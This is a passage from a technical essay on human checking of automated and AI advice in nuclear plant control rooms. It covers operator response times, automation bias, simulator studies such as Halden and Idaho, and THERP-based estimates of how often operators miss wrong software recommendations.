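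For fires, an expert panel suggested in 2004 that the time available should be twice the time a crew needs in a demonstration. An action that takes 15 minutes in the demonstration should therefore have 30 minutes available. The panel wanted to allow for delays that a demonstration cannot easily reproduce, such as smoke, noise and jammed equipment. The NRC later abandoned the rule it had been drafting and kept the panel's work only as an illustration, so doubling the time is not a requirement. With doubling, the feedwater crew would need 310 seconds and could cope with a shortfall of up to 32 kg per second.

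### Fixed time limits and the 30-minute rule

Engineers have also tried to set minimum times in advance, so that designers know which actions they can leave to people. The American Nuclear Society's standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), set criteria for the minimum time that designers had to allow for an operator's response, and for deciding whether an operator or an automatic system should start a safety function.

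The current edition of the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed in 2024) covers how to identify, calculate, validate and track the times for manual actions that have a time limit.

The NRC has accepted how the standard divides up a task but doubted its time intervals. Chapter 18 warns that the intervals in the 1994 edition were validated with analogue controls and may be inaccurate for newer ones. In the fire report, NRC staff and contractors judged the relevant data too limited and too broad, and found no sufficient technical basis for using them. A designer who took an interval from the 1994 edition for a digital display with diagnostic software would still need a simulator trial.

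Several countries use a simpler convention called the 30-minute rule. It usually requires that a plant's automatic systems be able to handle an accident for the first 30 minutes without help from the operators. The rule limits what designers may rely on, but it generally does not forbid operators to act sooner. A safety analysis under this rule could not rely on the feedwater operator, who has less than seven minutes, but he could still try to prevent a trip.

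The NRC's guidance uses a different 30-minute figure. Chapter 18 calls for closer review when the margin (the time available minus the time required) is less than about 30 minutes, and for at least two methods of validation. An action with 50 minutes available and 25 required would satisfy the other 30-minute rule but would still get closer review, because its margin is 25 minutes. The NRC sets no time beyond which an action needs no evaluation.

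The United States considered a general time criterion. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, the agency identified the issue in 1978, when existing plants relied on operators to respond to certain events. It closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements, because better training, plant-specific simulators, symptom-based procedures and risk studies of each plant had addressed the concern.

### Why fast protection is automatic

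When the feedwater shortfall leaves only 50 seconds, a crew that needs 155 cannot prevent the trip, so the reactor protection system has to act without them. Emergency cooling after a pipe break raises the same problem. In some older pressurised water reactors, operators had to switch the cooling pumps from a storage tank to recirculated water before the tank ran dry, and a larger break left them less time. *Item B-17* records that by 1982 the NRC had requirements for automating this switchover and for starting the auxiliary feedwater automatically.

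Reliability was another reason. In its 1982 analysis of the issue, the NRC assumed that automatic safety controls would fail about once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators would fail about once in 100 under severe short-term stress and about once in 1,000 later on. The NRC described the uncertainties in the analysis as very large.

An automatic trip is not Level 3, even though nobody approves it at the time, because it follows a fixed rule that engineers could examine before the plant started. A fixed rule works best when one response is safe for many different causes. Tripping the reactor on low water level protects it whether a pump, valve or instrument has failed. The choice between adding water and reducing the flow depends on which instrument is wrong, so it is harder to settle in advance.

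### How advice changes the time required

Diagnostic software can save time because checking a proposed cause is often quicker than finding one. Suppose that an unaided crew needs 150 seconds to diagnose the feedwater fault, compared with 90 seconds to check the software's diagnosis. If the crew finds the diagnosis wrong, it has to start again:

| Situation | Calculation | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
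| No software | 15 + 150 + 20 + 30 | 215 |
| Correct advice, checked and accepted | 15 + 90 + 20 + 30 | 155 |
| Wrong advice, checked and rejected, followed by the crew's own diagnosis | 15 + 90 + 150 + 20 + 30 | 305 |

Correct advice saves 60 seconds and wrong advice adds 90. The software therefore saves time on average if fewer than 40 percent of its recommendations are wrong, but this average is a poor guide to a particular fault. If the steam generator is losing 40 kg per second, the crew has 250 seconds. The crew would finish with 35 seconds to spare without the software, but 55 seconds late after wrong advice, even though the operator caught the mistake. The delay is shorter if the check also points to the real fault, which is another reason to show the main rival diagnosis on the display.

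A simulator trial that times only correct recommendations would miss this drawback. It could also reward a crew for skipping the check, which would cut the time required to 65 seconds but leave the recommendation unvetted. Crews would be most tempted to do this during fast faults. In the letdown fault at Idaho National Laboratory, the automatic isolation came about 57 seconds after the software's alert. A trained operator might be able to check a simple, familiar fault in that time, but the check assumed here takes 90 seconds.

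### Predicting action times from the screen

Trials with full crews are expensive and come late in the design, so researchers have looked for ways to predict action times earlier. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Safety-related operator actions* proposed a computer simulation that gives a probability distribution for the time needed to complete an action correctly. A distribution is more useful than a single estimate because it also shows how long slow crews might take.

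A recent model, ATIM, predicts the time for each step from the layout of a digital screen. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ATIM*, base it on ACT-R, a general computer model of how people see, think and move. ATIM adds up four parts:

time = visual search + cursor movement + thinking + interaction

Search takes longer when the screen shows more elements, and movement takes longer when the cursor has further to travel. Thinking time depends on how many elements have similar names. The interaction term adds time when a crowded screen also has many similar names.

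The researchers used records of students and operators who followed printed procedures and verified values on a simulated control screen. After removing failed attempts and outliers, they had 548 trials, 167 of them by operators. They fitted the model to 70 percent of the trials and tested it on the rest. Its predictions of the average time for each step were off by 3.17 seconds on average. Their correlation with the observed times was 0.664, which corresponds to about 44 percent of the variation between steps.

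This accuracy is useful for a quick comparison of two layouts. But all the trials came from one experimental environment, and the researchers divided them by user group and difficulty, so the same steps could appear in both the fitting and the test data. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well ATIM would work on another plant's screens. Xiao and colleagues also report smaller errors for operators than for students, 2.30 seconds versus 3.09. The overall figures reported with these match the results for the full data set, so this comparison seems to include trials used to fit the model.

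ATIM is weakest at predicting the time operators spend thinking and checking, which matters most for vetting. One step took operators 25.5 seconds on average, while the model predicted 17.5. The researchers suggest that such errors may come from steps where people hesitate, verify something or search again. For an operator and a step with the average features of the "hard" group, their formula gives about 12 seconds, of which cursor movement accounts for 10.5 and the thinking term for less than a hundredth of a second. An operator needs more thinking time than that to decide whether a level instrument has failed.

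A designer could still use ATIM to estimate how long it takes to find the readings for a check. Six such steps would take about 72 seconds. If every prediction were 3.17 seconds too low, the total would be 19 seconds short. The designer would also have to add time for working out what the readings mean, and ATIM does not model time pressure.

### Taking control back from the software

At Level 3, the software can act within the 50 seconds that are too short for a human check. If it acts wrongly, the supervisor has to notice the action already under way, work out why it is wrong, take control of the valve and reverse the movement. The takeover time is the time he needs to do all this.

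Suppose the controller's level instrument has failed low, so the controller is adding 20 kg of water per second too much. If the steam generator can take another 8,000 kg before the turbine trips, the crew has 400 seconds. At Level 2, the software wrongly diagnoses a fault in the flow instrument and recommends more water. The crew needs 305 seconds to reject this advice, find the real fault and reduce the flow, so it finishes in time.

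Level 3 software with the same wrong diagnosis opens the valve further at once and raises the surplus to 50 kg per second, which leaves 160 seconds before the turbine trips. Without an approval request to alert him, the supervisor might take 60 seconds to notice the problem instead of 15. With another 150 seconds for diagnosis, 20 for agreement and 30 to take over and close the valve, he needs 260 seconds in total, so the turbine trips 100 seconds before he finishes. Even if he closed the valve in time, the extra water would still be in the steam generator.

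The NRC's fire report covers a similar problem, in which a fire makes equipment move unexpectedly. According to the report, operators are likely to miss a change that sets off no alarm, such as a valve closing when the only sign is a change in the indicator lights. Analysts following the report also time the response from the worst moment at which the equipment could fail. The equivalent for Level 3 software would be to assume that it wrongly opens the valve when the water level is already high.

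Too little work can also slow the supervisor. In Chapter 18, the NRC notes that inattention can cause operators to delay or overlook tasks, and that insufficient workload is a concern in highly automated plants, where operators mainly monitor. A short simulator trial could underestimate the takeover time because the crew expects something to go wrong. In a more realistic trial, the software would run correctly for hours before making a mistake.

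## How the human check fails

An operator with plenty of time can still get the check wrong. Suppose a crew has 400 seconds to check a recommendation to raise feedwater flow and needs only 155. The operator might accept the advice even though the level instrument has failed low, or refuse it even though the flow instrument really does read high. He might press the accept button without looking at any other reading. Or, after years of leaving diagnosis to the software, he might look at the right readings and no longer know what they mean.

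Human factors researchers have names for these failures. Automation bias leads people to accept wrong advice, and under-trust leads them to reject good advice. Complacency is approving without looking, and skill loss is a gradual weakening of the ability to judge. A remedy for one can make another worse. For example, an operator who has learned to suspect the software may catch more of its mistakes but may also reject more of its good advice.

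### What each failure leaves in the records

| Failure | Sign in plant or simulator records | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting wrong advice | The operator moved the valve as recommended while an available reading contradicted the diagnosis | The contradicting reading was hard to find |
| Rejecting right advice | The operator refused, and a later instrument check confirmed the diagnosis | The evidence was still unclear at the time |
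| Approving without looking | Approval came within seconds, and the operator opened no other display | He read a panel that the computer does not log |
| Losing the skill to judge | Without the software, the crew diagnoses faults more slowly or less accurately than it used to | The later faults were harder |

The share of advice that an operator accepts reveals little. It is more useful to compare how often he accepts right advice with how often he accepts wrong advice:

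discrimination = share of right advice accepted − share of wrong advice accepted

Suppose 5 percent of recommendations are wrong. Operator A accepts 98 percent of the right ones and 90 percent of the wrong ones. Operator B accepts 85 percent of the right ones and 15 percent of the wrong ones. Discrimination, the difference between the two acceptance rates, is 8 points for A and 70 for B. A still makes more correct decisions overall, 93.6 percent against 85 percent, because wrong recommendations are rare. But she adds almost no protection against the software's mistakes, because she rejects only 10 percent of them.

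Plant records alone would rarely show whether an operator reliably catches wrong recommendations, because a good advisory system makes few of them. Instructors can insert wrong recommendations on purpose in a simulator, but they need to do it many times, because an operator who misses a quarter of them would still catch ten in a row about 6 percent of the time.

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used the logs of a simulated formaldehyde plant to measure participants' behaviour, including how soon they switched a valve to manual, how many procedures and plant displays they opened, and how they dealt with alarms. A real plant could collect similar data without asking operators to wear eye trackers. The data would need interpretation, since an operator who opens many displays may be checking thoroughly or may be lost.

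### Nuclear simulator studies

Operators who mainly watch automation may lose track of what it is doing, which researchers call being "out of the loop". In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed four simulator studies from 1998 to 2009 to see whether this happens in nuclear plant control.

In the 2009 study at Halden, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50 percent power and did basic monitoring, while the operators helped when a system failed. To find moments when a crew was out of the loop, the researchers looked for unusually low awareness or poor performance, and used an expert observer, video, simulator logs and interviews. They identified 17 probable cases, against 127 in which the crew was in the loop, and examined the 17 more closely. They did not find the decline in performance they had expected.

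These operators had never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant. They may have watched it more closely than they would after a year without trouble, so the result is weak evidence about complacency. The experiment also varied staffing, displays and scenario difficulty, which makes the effect of automation harder to isolate.

The 1998 study exposed a basic problem with measuring automation. Three experts had rated how automated six realistic scenarios were, and Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the ratings from the number of automatic devices involved, how long each was active, and how much the operators did by hand. They could justify almost any rating by changing the formula. In a real plant, a feedwater controller, an interlock and a person may all be acting at once, so "more automation" is not a single quantity.

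The other two studies varied only how much of a written procedure the software handled. On a simulator owned by the French utility EDF, participants did routine work more efficiently with automated procedures (*F*(2,10) = 6.80). Automation accounted for about 58 percent of the variation in efficiency that other known effects did not explain (partial eta squared ≈ 0.58). Automation had no detectable effect on workload, awareness or how participants handled failures.

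The EDF sample was very small, about six people if everyone used every version. It is also unclear who the participants were. Jamieson and Skraaning first describe them as mostly engineers, who worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system, but later list them as licensed operators.

The last experiment, on a Halden simulator, compared manual procedures with three degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning published it in full as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures, and more automation had no detectable effect on their workload or on their performance after a failure. Their situation awareness (their grasp of what the plant was doing) rose with automation, although the researchers had expected it to fall.

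That rise is weaker evidence than it first appears. The overall test was borderline (*F*(3,63) = 2.68, *p* = 0.05), which gives a partial eta squared of about 0.11. Jamieson and Skraaning note in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the reported figure of 0.30 comes from a separate test for a steady upward trend. The operators themselves also reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty as automation increased (effect size 0.20), which points the other way.

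### The lumberjack effect

The Halden result conflicts with the "lumberjack effect", a well-known generalisation that more automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. The main support for the effect is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies led by Linda Onnasch. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise the meta-analysis's findings and defend them against Jamieson and Skraaning.

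In the 18 studies, people with more automation did better at routine work and had a lower workload, but they had lower situation awareness and coped worse when the automation failed. For the feedwater valve, this would favour Level 3 during routine operation and Level 2 when the software is wrong.

Jamieson and Skraaning object that most of the evidence comes from students doing laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 studies used other participants, and those four show no common pattern. With more automation, routine performance improved among airline pilots in one study and declined among military personnel in another. It did not change reliably in the other two, one of which tested air traffic controllers.

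This objection limits how far the meta-analysis applies to control rooms, but it does not show that professionals are immune. The meta-analysis ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly, so a small study that could not detect an effect receives the same zero as a large study that found none, and studies with professionals tend to be small.

### Why the results differ

Wickens and colleagues' most important objection is that the plant equipment failed at Halden, not the automation. The crews used procedure software to test a pressure relief system, and a valve in that system failed to close while the software kept working. The lumberjack effect applies when the automation itself fails, for example by suggesting a wrong step or leaving out a critical fact.

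The same distinction applies to the feedwater adviser. If the feedwater valve jams while the adviser is working properly, its advice should help the crew find the jam. If the adviser mistakes a failed level instrument for a failed flow instrument, the crew has to notice that the advice is wrong. The Halden experiment resembles the jammed-valve case. It gives some evidence that automated procedures need not make crews worse at handling plant faults, but it does not test whether crews catch wrong advice.

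How awareness was measured may explain another part of the difference. The Halden researchers asked operators how important various plant parameters were at a given moment. As Wickens and colleagues point out, an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Someone vetting a feedwater recommendation needs to know both, but the Halden measure mainly covers importance. General knowledge of the plant could also raise an operator's score.

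Wickens and colleagues also note that, with only eight crews, the study could have missed a real effect on failure performance. In a simple comparison of two conditions, eight crews give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is large, about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the individual crews' differences between conditions. But low power cannot explain why awareness moved in the opposite direction from that predicted.

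Expertise remains a plausible explanation. Licensed operators have long training and work in crews, so one member may notice what another has missed. Testing this would require an experiment in which licensed crews use software that gives wrong advice, and neither side of the dispute has one.

### An experiment with approval, delegation and full automation

An Idaho National Laboratory experiment comes closer to comparing Level 2 with Level 3. Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, had 16 laboratory employees run a simulated chemical plant. Only four had worked as process operators. Each participant spent about ten hours on the experiment. Before the trials began, each had to control the plant for ten minutes without a safety shutdown.

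The participants worked with four arrangements. In the manual version, they controlled everything. In the approval version, the software proposed a correction when a reading was about to leave its permitted range, and carried it out if the participant confirmed. In the delegation version, the participant could hand whole sections of the plant to the software. In the automatic version, the software ran the plant and the participant intervened when it failed.

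The researchers measured how long any reading was out of range during the three minutes around a change in customer demand, and during the minute after a fault:

| Arrangement | Around a change in demand (seconds) | After a fault (seconds) | Average safety shutdowns after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 24.5 | 5.8 | 0.06 |
| Approval | 16.6 | 7.0 | 0.06 |
| Delegation | 9.4 | 11.9 | 0.11 |
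| Automatic | 5.5 | 16.7 | 0.13 |

These results fit the lumberjack pattern, in which more automation improves routine performance but makes failures harder to handle. The approval version is the most encouraging for Level 2, because it cut the time out of range during routine changes by about a third and added only 1.2 seconds after a fault. Delegation did worse after faults. Delegation resembles the borderline design in which an operator authorises software to manage the feedwater until someone repairs an instrument.

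The table does not show which arrangement is best. Compared with approval, full automation saved 11.1 seconds at each change in demand and lost 9.7 seconds at each fault. If routine changes are much more common than faults, full automation saves time overall. The case for approval then depends on a second out of range being much more harmful after a fault than during a routine change. That is likely in a nuclear plant, but it was not part of the experiment.

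Inattention may not explain all of the delay after a fault. With automatic control, the participant had to switch the faulty pump to manual before correcting it, which took time even if he noticed the fault at once. Le Blanc and colleagues conclude that awareness was lower with more automation, but the awareness scores differ very little. Memory of recent events averaged 5.81 out of 6 in the manual version and 5.73 in the automatic one. Participants scored lowest in the manual version on a question about which readings were currently out of range.

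Performance varied more between people than between arrangements. The best participant averaged 2 seconds out of range after a fault, and the worst averaged 35. In an earlier version of the experiment, with 101 psychology students, there was no measurable difference between approval and delegation, perhaps because an hour was too short to learn the task.

Le Blanc and colleagues report how well participants recovered from faults under each arrangement. They do not report how often participants confirmed a bad suggestion, so their results don't show how well people vetted advice.

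### Advice from AI

Amazu and colleagues tested AI advice more directly. They divided 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, into four groups of 23. One group had a basic alarm system and paper procedures. The second had a system that filtered out less important alarms, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth had all of this plus an AI decision support system. Comparing the last two groups shows what the AI added, if the groups were otherwise alike.

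Each participant dealt with three faults. In one, the tank's automatic pressure control failed and he had to adjust the nitrogen supply by hand. In another, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly, so he also had to regulate a pump. The hardest fault set off a flood of alarms, and he had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes.

All three faults were in the plant's equipment, so the experiment tests whether advice helps people respond to alarms. A good result for the AI group would not show that its members could recognise bad advice. With 23 people in each group, the experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a fairly large effect, about 0.85 standard deviations, and could miss smaller ones.

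No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given licensed nuclear operators advice from a language model and measured their decisions. The closest work, the NuHF-Claw study by Xiao and colleagues, had no licensed participants.

Language models may affect trust in a way that older decision aids did not. The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) ask developers to consider how AI failures affect people who work with more human-like systems, such as conversational assistants. In the Argonne test, GPT-4 gave poor reasons for a correct conclusion. Existing trials do not show how often such an explanation would mislead an operator, which is a serious gap.

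### What repeated exposure does

Most trials also end before habits have time to form. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them medical. Only 51 (18.6 percent) dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use of the algorithm.

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that a longer trial could estimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that crews correctly handle the following shares of faults in the same month:

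| Crew's history with the adviser | Faults handled correctly |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 80% |
| Has it for the first time this month | 88% |
| Has had it all along | 84% |
| Had it until now, but works without it this month | 72% |

In this example, the immediate effect, the gain from using the adviser for the first time, is 8 points. The habituation effect, the change from first use to long use, is −4 points. These add up to the global effect of 4 points, the gain from having the adviser all along rather than never. The skilling effect, the difference between crews that have just lost the adviser and crews that never had it, is −8 points.

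A short trial would show the 8-point gain but miss that half of it disappeared as crews grew used to the adviser, and that they became worse at working alone. Negative habituation could come from growing automation bias or from "alert fatigue", in which people start to ignore advice after seeing too much of it. Habituation can also be positive, if people learn when the software is reliable.

Many trials randomly turn an algorithm's advice on or off for each decision. Wang and Baiocchi show that this gives misleading results if earlier advice affects later decisions, since people may carry habits formed with the advice into decisions made without it. They propose giving some people the algorithm throughout and others no access to it, while the rest gain or lose it at staggered times. Utilities could run such a trial during nuclear crews' regular simulator training, but several would have to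 take part because a single plant has too few crews.

Concern about lost skill long predates modern AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. Automation usually left the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. Software that diagnoses ordinary faults creates a similar difficulty, because the operator gets less practice at diagnosis but still has to judge the software's advice when a fault is unusual.

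There is little direct evidence of skill loss in nuclear control rooms. The simulator experiments were too short to detect it, and in the Idaho experiment people became more skilled as they practised. Skill loss is still a reasonable prediction for diagnostic advisers, but its size and speed are unknown. To measure it, a utility could start by recording how well crews diagnose faults before an adviser is installed.

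### Training on wrong advice

The most direct remedy for automation bias is to let crews experience wrong recommendations in a simulator. An instructor might make the level instrument read falsely low, have the adviser incorrectly report that the flow instrument is faulty, and see whether the operator checks the valve position before adding water. Afterwards the crew can discuss which reading would have exposed the mistake.

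The Idaho experiment gives indirect evidence that practice with faults helps. The time out of range after a fault fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day to 8.1 on the fourth, a drop of 46 percent, and most of the improvement came by the second day. But the time after routine changes fell by a larger proportion, from 6.1 to 2.4 seconds, so the participants may just have become better at running the plant. The experiment also had no group that practised without faults, so it cannot show that training on wrong advice improves vetting.

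Such training does not slow the response to a real fault, but it takes simulator time. Six 20-minute scenarios would take two hours per crew, plus the discussion afterwards. Some scenarios should run without the adviser so that operators keep practising diagnosis themselves.

The proportion of wrong advice in training also matters. Wang and Baiocchi cite experiments in which people who saw an algorithm make early mistakes became sceptical and later relied on it too little. If half the recommendations in training are wrong but only one in twenty is wrong in the plant, operators may learn to reject good advice. Instructors should mix in many correct recommendations and score both the acceptance of wrong advice and the rejection of correct advice, because otherwise a crew that rejected everything would appear to have learned the lesson.

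### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to hide the software's diagnosis until the operator has entered his own. This protects him from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. If the two diagnoses match, that is also stronger evidence that they are correct than if he had only endorsed the software's. The match is still weak evidence if both relied on the same faulty instrument.

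None of the Halden or Idaho experiments tested this order of work, so its benefit for nuclear operators is unproven. It also takes longer. In the earlier feedwater example, checking and acting on correct advice took 155 seconds, including 90 for the check. If the operator first makes his own diagnosis in 150 seconds and then spends 15 comparing it with the software's, the total rises to 230 seconds. The largest shortfall the crew can handle then drops from about 65 to 43 kg per second.

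The crew takes 230 seconds, compared with 215 without the software, so the adviser no longer saves time and serves only as a second opinion. It would also relieve operators of less work. In the Idaho experiment, participants reported the highest workload with manual control and the next highest with approval.

In a quicker version, the operator makes one observation instead of a full diagnosis. Before the recommendation appears, he might state whether the feedwater valve is further open or further closed than usual. If this takes 15 seconds, the total is 170 seconds and the crew can handle a shortfall of up to about 59 kg per second. He would then have noted the reading that distinguishes the two instrument faults before the software could influence him. Making a full diagnosis first is more suitable for slow faults, such as an instrument that drifts over a week.

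### Showing uncertainty

Software can also display how uncertain its advice is, so that the operator checks doubtful advice more carefully. The transparency trials gave mixed evidence on whether showing operators more about automation helps. In the tests that Skraaning and colleagues reviewed, awareness improved slightly in one experiment and not at all in another. Most effects on workload were weak, although one experiment found large effects on some parts of it. The tests also varied features other than the display of uncertainty, so they do not show how much that display helps by itself.

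Having software mark doubtful recommendations could save the operator considerable time. Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and the software marks 20 as doubtful, including 8 of the wrong ones. If the operator spends 90 seconds on each marked recommendation and 30 seconds on each of the others, the average check takes 42 seconds instead of 90.

Operators save effort by looking less closely at the 80 unmarked recommendations, two of which are wrong. Once they learn that unmarked advice is nearly always right, they have good reason to stop checking it. The display could therefore reduce automation bias for doubtful advice but encourage complacency about the rest. As with a green colour code, operators would still need to check unmarked advice against other instruments.

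## How much safety the check adds

At Level 2, two things have to go wrong before bad advice moves the feedwater valve: the software makes a wrong recommendation, and the operator doesn't notice. The probability of both is a product:

probability of acting on wrong advice = *q* × *m*

Here *q* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, and *m* is the share of those that the operator misses. Suppose, with invented values, that *q* is 2 percent and that *m* is 5 percent for an operator with fully independent evidence. Out of 10,000 recommendations, 200 are wrong. The operator stops 190 of these and acts on the other 10, which are 0.1 percent of all recommendations. Software that controlled the valve itself would carry out all 200 wrong recommendations.

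### What rejected advice costs

The operator also turns down some advice that is right. If *r* is the share of right recommendations that he rejects, then

probability of rejecting right advice = (1 − *q*) × *r*

If *r* is 3 percent, an invented figure, the reviewer rejects 294 of the 9,800 right recommendations and stops 190 wrong ones. The check therefore reduces total harm only if carrying out a wrong recommendation is more than about 1.5 times as harmful as rejecting a right one (294 ÷ 190).

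This condition is easy to meet in a slow fault. An operator who rejects good advice then makes his own diagnosis, and if he reaches the same answer a few minutes later, he has lost only time. In a fast fault he has no time for a second diagnosis, and rejecting good advice may end in the same automatic trip as accepting bad advice. If it does, the check would do more harm than good with these figures.

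More accurate software also makes the check harder to justify. If only 0.2 percent of recommendations are wrong and the operator behaves as before, he stops 19 wrong actions and blocks 299 right ones. A wrong action would have to be about 16 times as harmful as a blocked right one for the check to do more good than harm. That figure would be lower if the operator rejected good advice less often.

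### When the same evidence misleads both

The 5 percent figure assumes that the software and the operator fail independently, which would not be true if, for example, both relied on the same stuck level channel. Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (final version 1983) gives a standard method of adjusting for dependence, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). An analyst judges how closely two tasks are related in function, place and time, picks one of five levels of dependence, and applies the formula for that level.

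Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that the five formulas are versions of a single one:

*m* = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*

In this formula, *k* is the chance of missing the error with independent evidence, and *a* is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. With *q* at 2 percent and *k* at 5 percent, the feedwater crew gets these results:

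| Dependence | THERP formula for *m* | Degree *a* | Wrong advice missed | Probability of acting on wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 0 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) ÷ 20 | 5% | 9.75% | About 0.2% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) ÷ 7 | 14.3% | 18.6% | 0.37% |
| High | (1 + *k*) ÷ 2 | 50% | 52.5% | 1.05% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% | 2% |

*a* can be read as the share of the software's mistakes that the operator is certain to miss. If one in seven of its wrong recommendations comes from a fault that also corrupts every reading he looks at, he misses all of those and 5 percent of the rest. That is moderate dependence, and it makes a wrong action almost four times as likely as it would be with independent evidence.

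The formula also shows that reducing dependence can lower risk more than training operators does. Suppose dependence is high and a plant trains its operators until they miss only 1 percent of independent errors instead of 5. The probability of acting on wrong advice falls from 1.05 to 1.01 percent. If the plant keeps its existing training but gives operators a separate level channel that reduces the dependence to low, the probability falls to about 0.2 percent.

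Dependence can come from complete trust in the software as well as from sensors. CNSC, ONR and NRC warn that such trust effectively bypasses human verification, so an operator who has it belongs in the bottom row of the table even if he has three working level channels in front of him.

### What the THERP values rest on

Sandia wrote the handbook to estimate human errors in nuclear plants. It is typically used for cases where one person makes a mistake and the same person or a colleague may then repeat it or fail to catch it. The 1980 draft, which the NRC sponsored, treats dependence between human events as "the rule rather than the exception". It also warns that no procedure exists for mechanically combining basic error probabilities, so the analyst has to study the task and judge each case.

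THERP was not built for a person checking a machine. Two technicians may share a habit or misread the same instruction, whereas a program and an operator are linked by common sensors, a display and the operator's past experience with the program. "High dependence" may therefore not have the same value for a person and a neural network as it does for two people. This makes the table useful for showing how sensitive the result is to dependence, but much less useful as a prediction.

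THERP's formulas also cannot represent a favourable influence, because *m* can never be lower than *k*. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, contrast THERP's few fixed levels with the full range of dependence that probability theory allows. That range includes negative dependence, in which one error makes the next less likely. For example, an operator who saw the adviser fail last week may check its next recommendation unusually well and miss fewer than 5 percent of errors.

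The values have little support even between people. According to Yang and Park, the degrees of 5, 14.3 and 50 percent had no documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them once data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years.

Yang and Park made a first attempt at a revision. They used records of student operators raising a simulated reactor from 2 to 50 percent power, because professional operators rarely made errors on such a simple simulator. For pairs of actions, they counted how often a student who failed the first also failed the second, and calculated *a* from these counts. The eight pairs they list give values from about 20 to 100 percent, averaging 54 percent. All eight exceed THERP's value for moderate dependence.

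If these values applied to the feedwater crew, the probability of acting on wrong advice would be between about 0.5 and 2 percent. The values are probably too high. Each is based on 12 to 16 trials, and every pair of actions on the list had at least one student who failed both. A pair with no double failure would have given a value of zero. One of the 100 percent values comes from a single student who failed both actions.

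The choice of *k* probably raises the estimates too. Yang and Park could not measure an error rate free of dependence, so they borrowed 0.1 percent from another method, SPAR-H. Their students failed the first action in these pairs between 6 and 33 percent of the time, which suggests a much higher rate. With a *k* of 10 percent, the lowest of the eight estimates would drop from 20 to about 11 percent. Some of the remainder may reflect differences in skill, since a weak student is more likely to fail any two tasks, whether or not one affects the other.

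Yang and Park's regression is more suggestive for control room design. Other things being equal, dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions were in different areas of the interface. It was about 28 points higher when the actions involved different kinds of mental activity, perhaps because a diagnosis and the action that follows it form one continuous task. The model explained only 37 percent of the variation, and Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary. If the effect of separate areas held for operators and software, putting the checking instruments on their own panel would add some value beyond that of the instruments themselves.

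### Why the other inputs are hard to obtain

An analyst who settled on a value for *a* would still need *q*, the share of recommendations that are wrong. The three regulators state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, so there is no accepted source for *q*. They add that testing alone cannot give significant assurance of safety for most AI systems, because they have too many internal states to test. Test results can also quickly become obsolete if a system keeps adapting in service.

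Even under ideal conditions, it takes a very large number of tests to show that a program rarely makes mistakes. If a program passes *n* independent tests without a mistake, an engineer can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below roughly 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that the rate is below 2 percent would take about 150 error-free tests, and showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million. The tests would also need the same mix of faults and plant conditions as real operation, and nobody knows that mix for rare faults.

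The mix matters because *q* depends on the plant state as well as the software. Bye notes that engineers can, to some extent, validate that a machine learning algorithm gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. Such a program errs every time particular plant states occur, rather than at random. If 5 percent of recommendations come during load changes, an average error rate of 2 percent could consist of 1 percent at steady power and 21 percent during load changes. An operator who relied on the average would check far too little during load changes.

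Estimates of *k* have a longer history, but they too involve much extrapolation. The 1980 draft of the handbook reports that its contributors never found an experiment with conditions identical to those of the task they were analysing. One remedy it describes is a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes an estimate and checks whether the result for the whole system changes. In an early reactor risk study, substantial changes in the human error estimates had little effect on the results for some large subsystems. For the feedwater check, changing *k* has little effect on the result if dependence is high, but a very large effect if it is low.

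### Whether to analyse the person and the software separately

It would be convenient to have software engineers estimate *q*, have human reliability analysts estimate *m*, and multiply the two. Bye asks whether this is legitimate, or whether the person and the AI have to be analysed as one system.

Bye's answer is fairly conservative. He thinks plants would still rely on probabilistic risk assessment, which works out what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences are. He suggests that AI may not add new kinds of human failure to those automation already creates, because the person's role matters, not how engineers built the machine. Most modern human reliability methods start from the person, so he thinks analysts can still use them for the human side.

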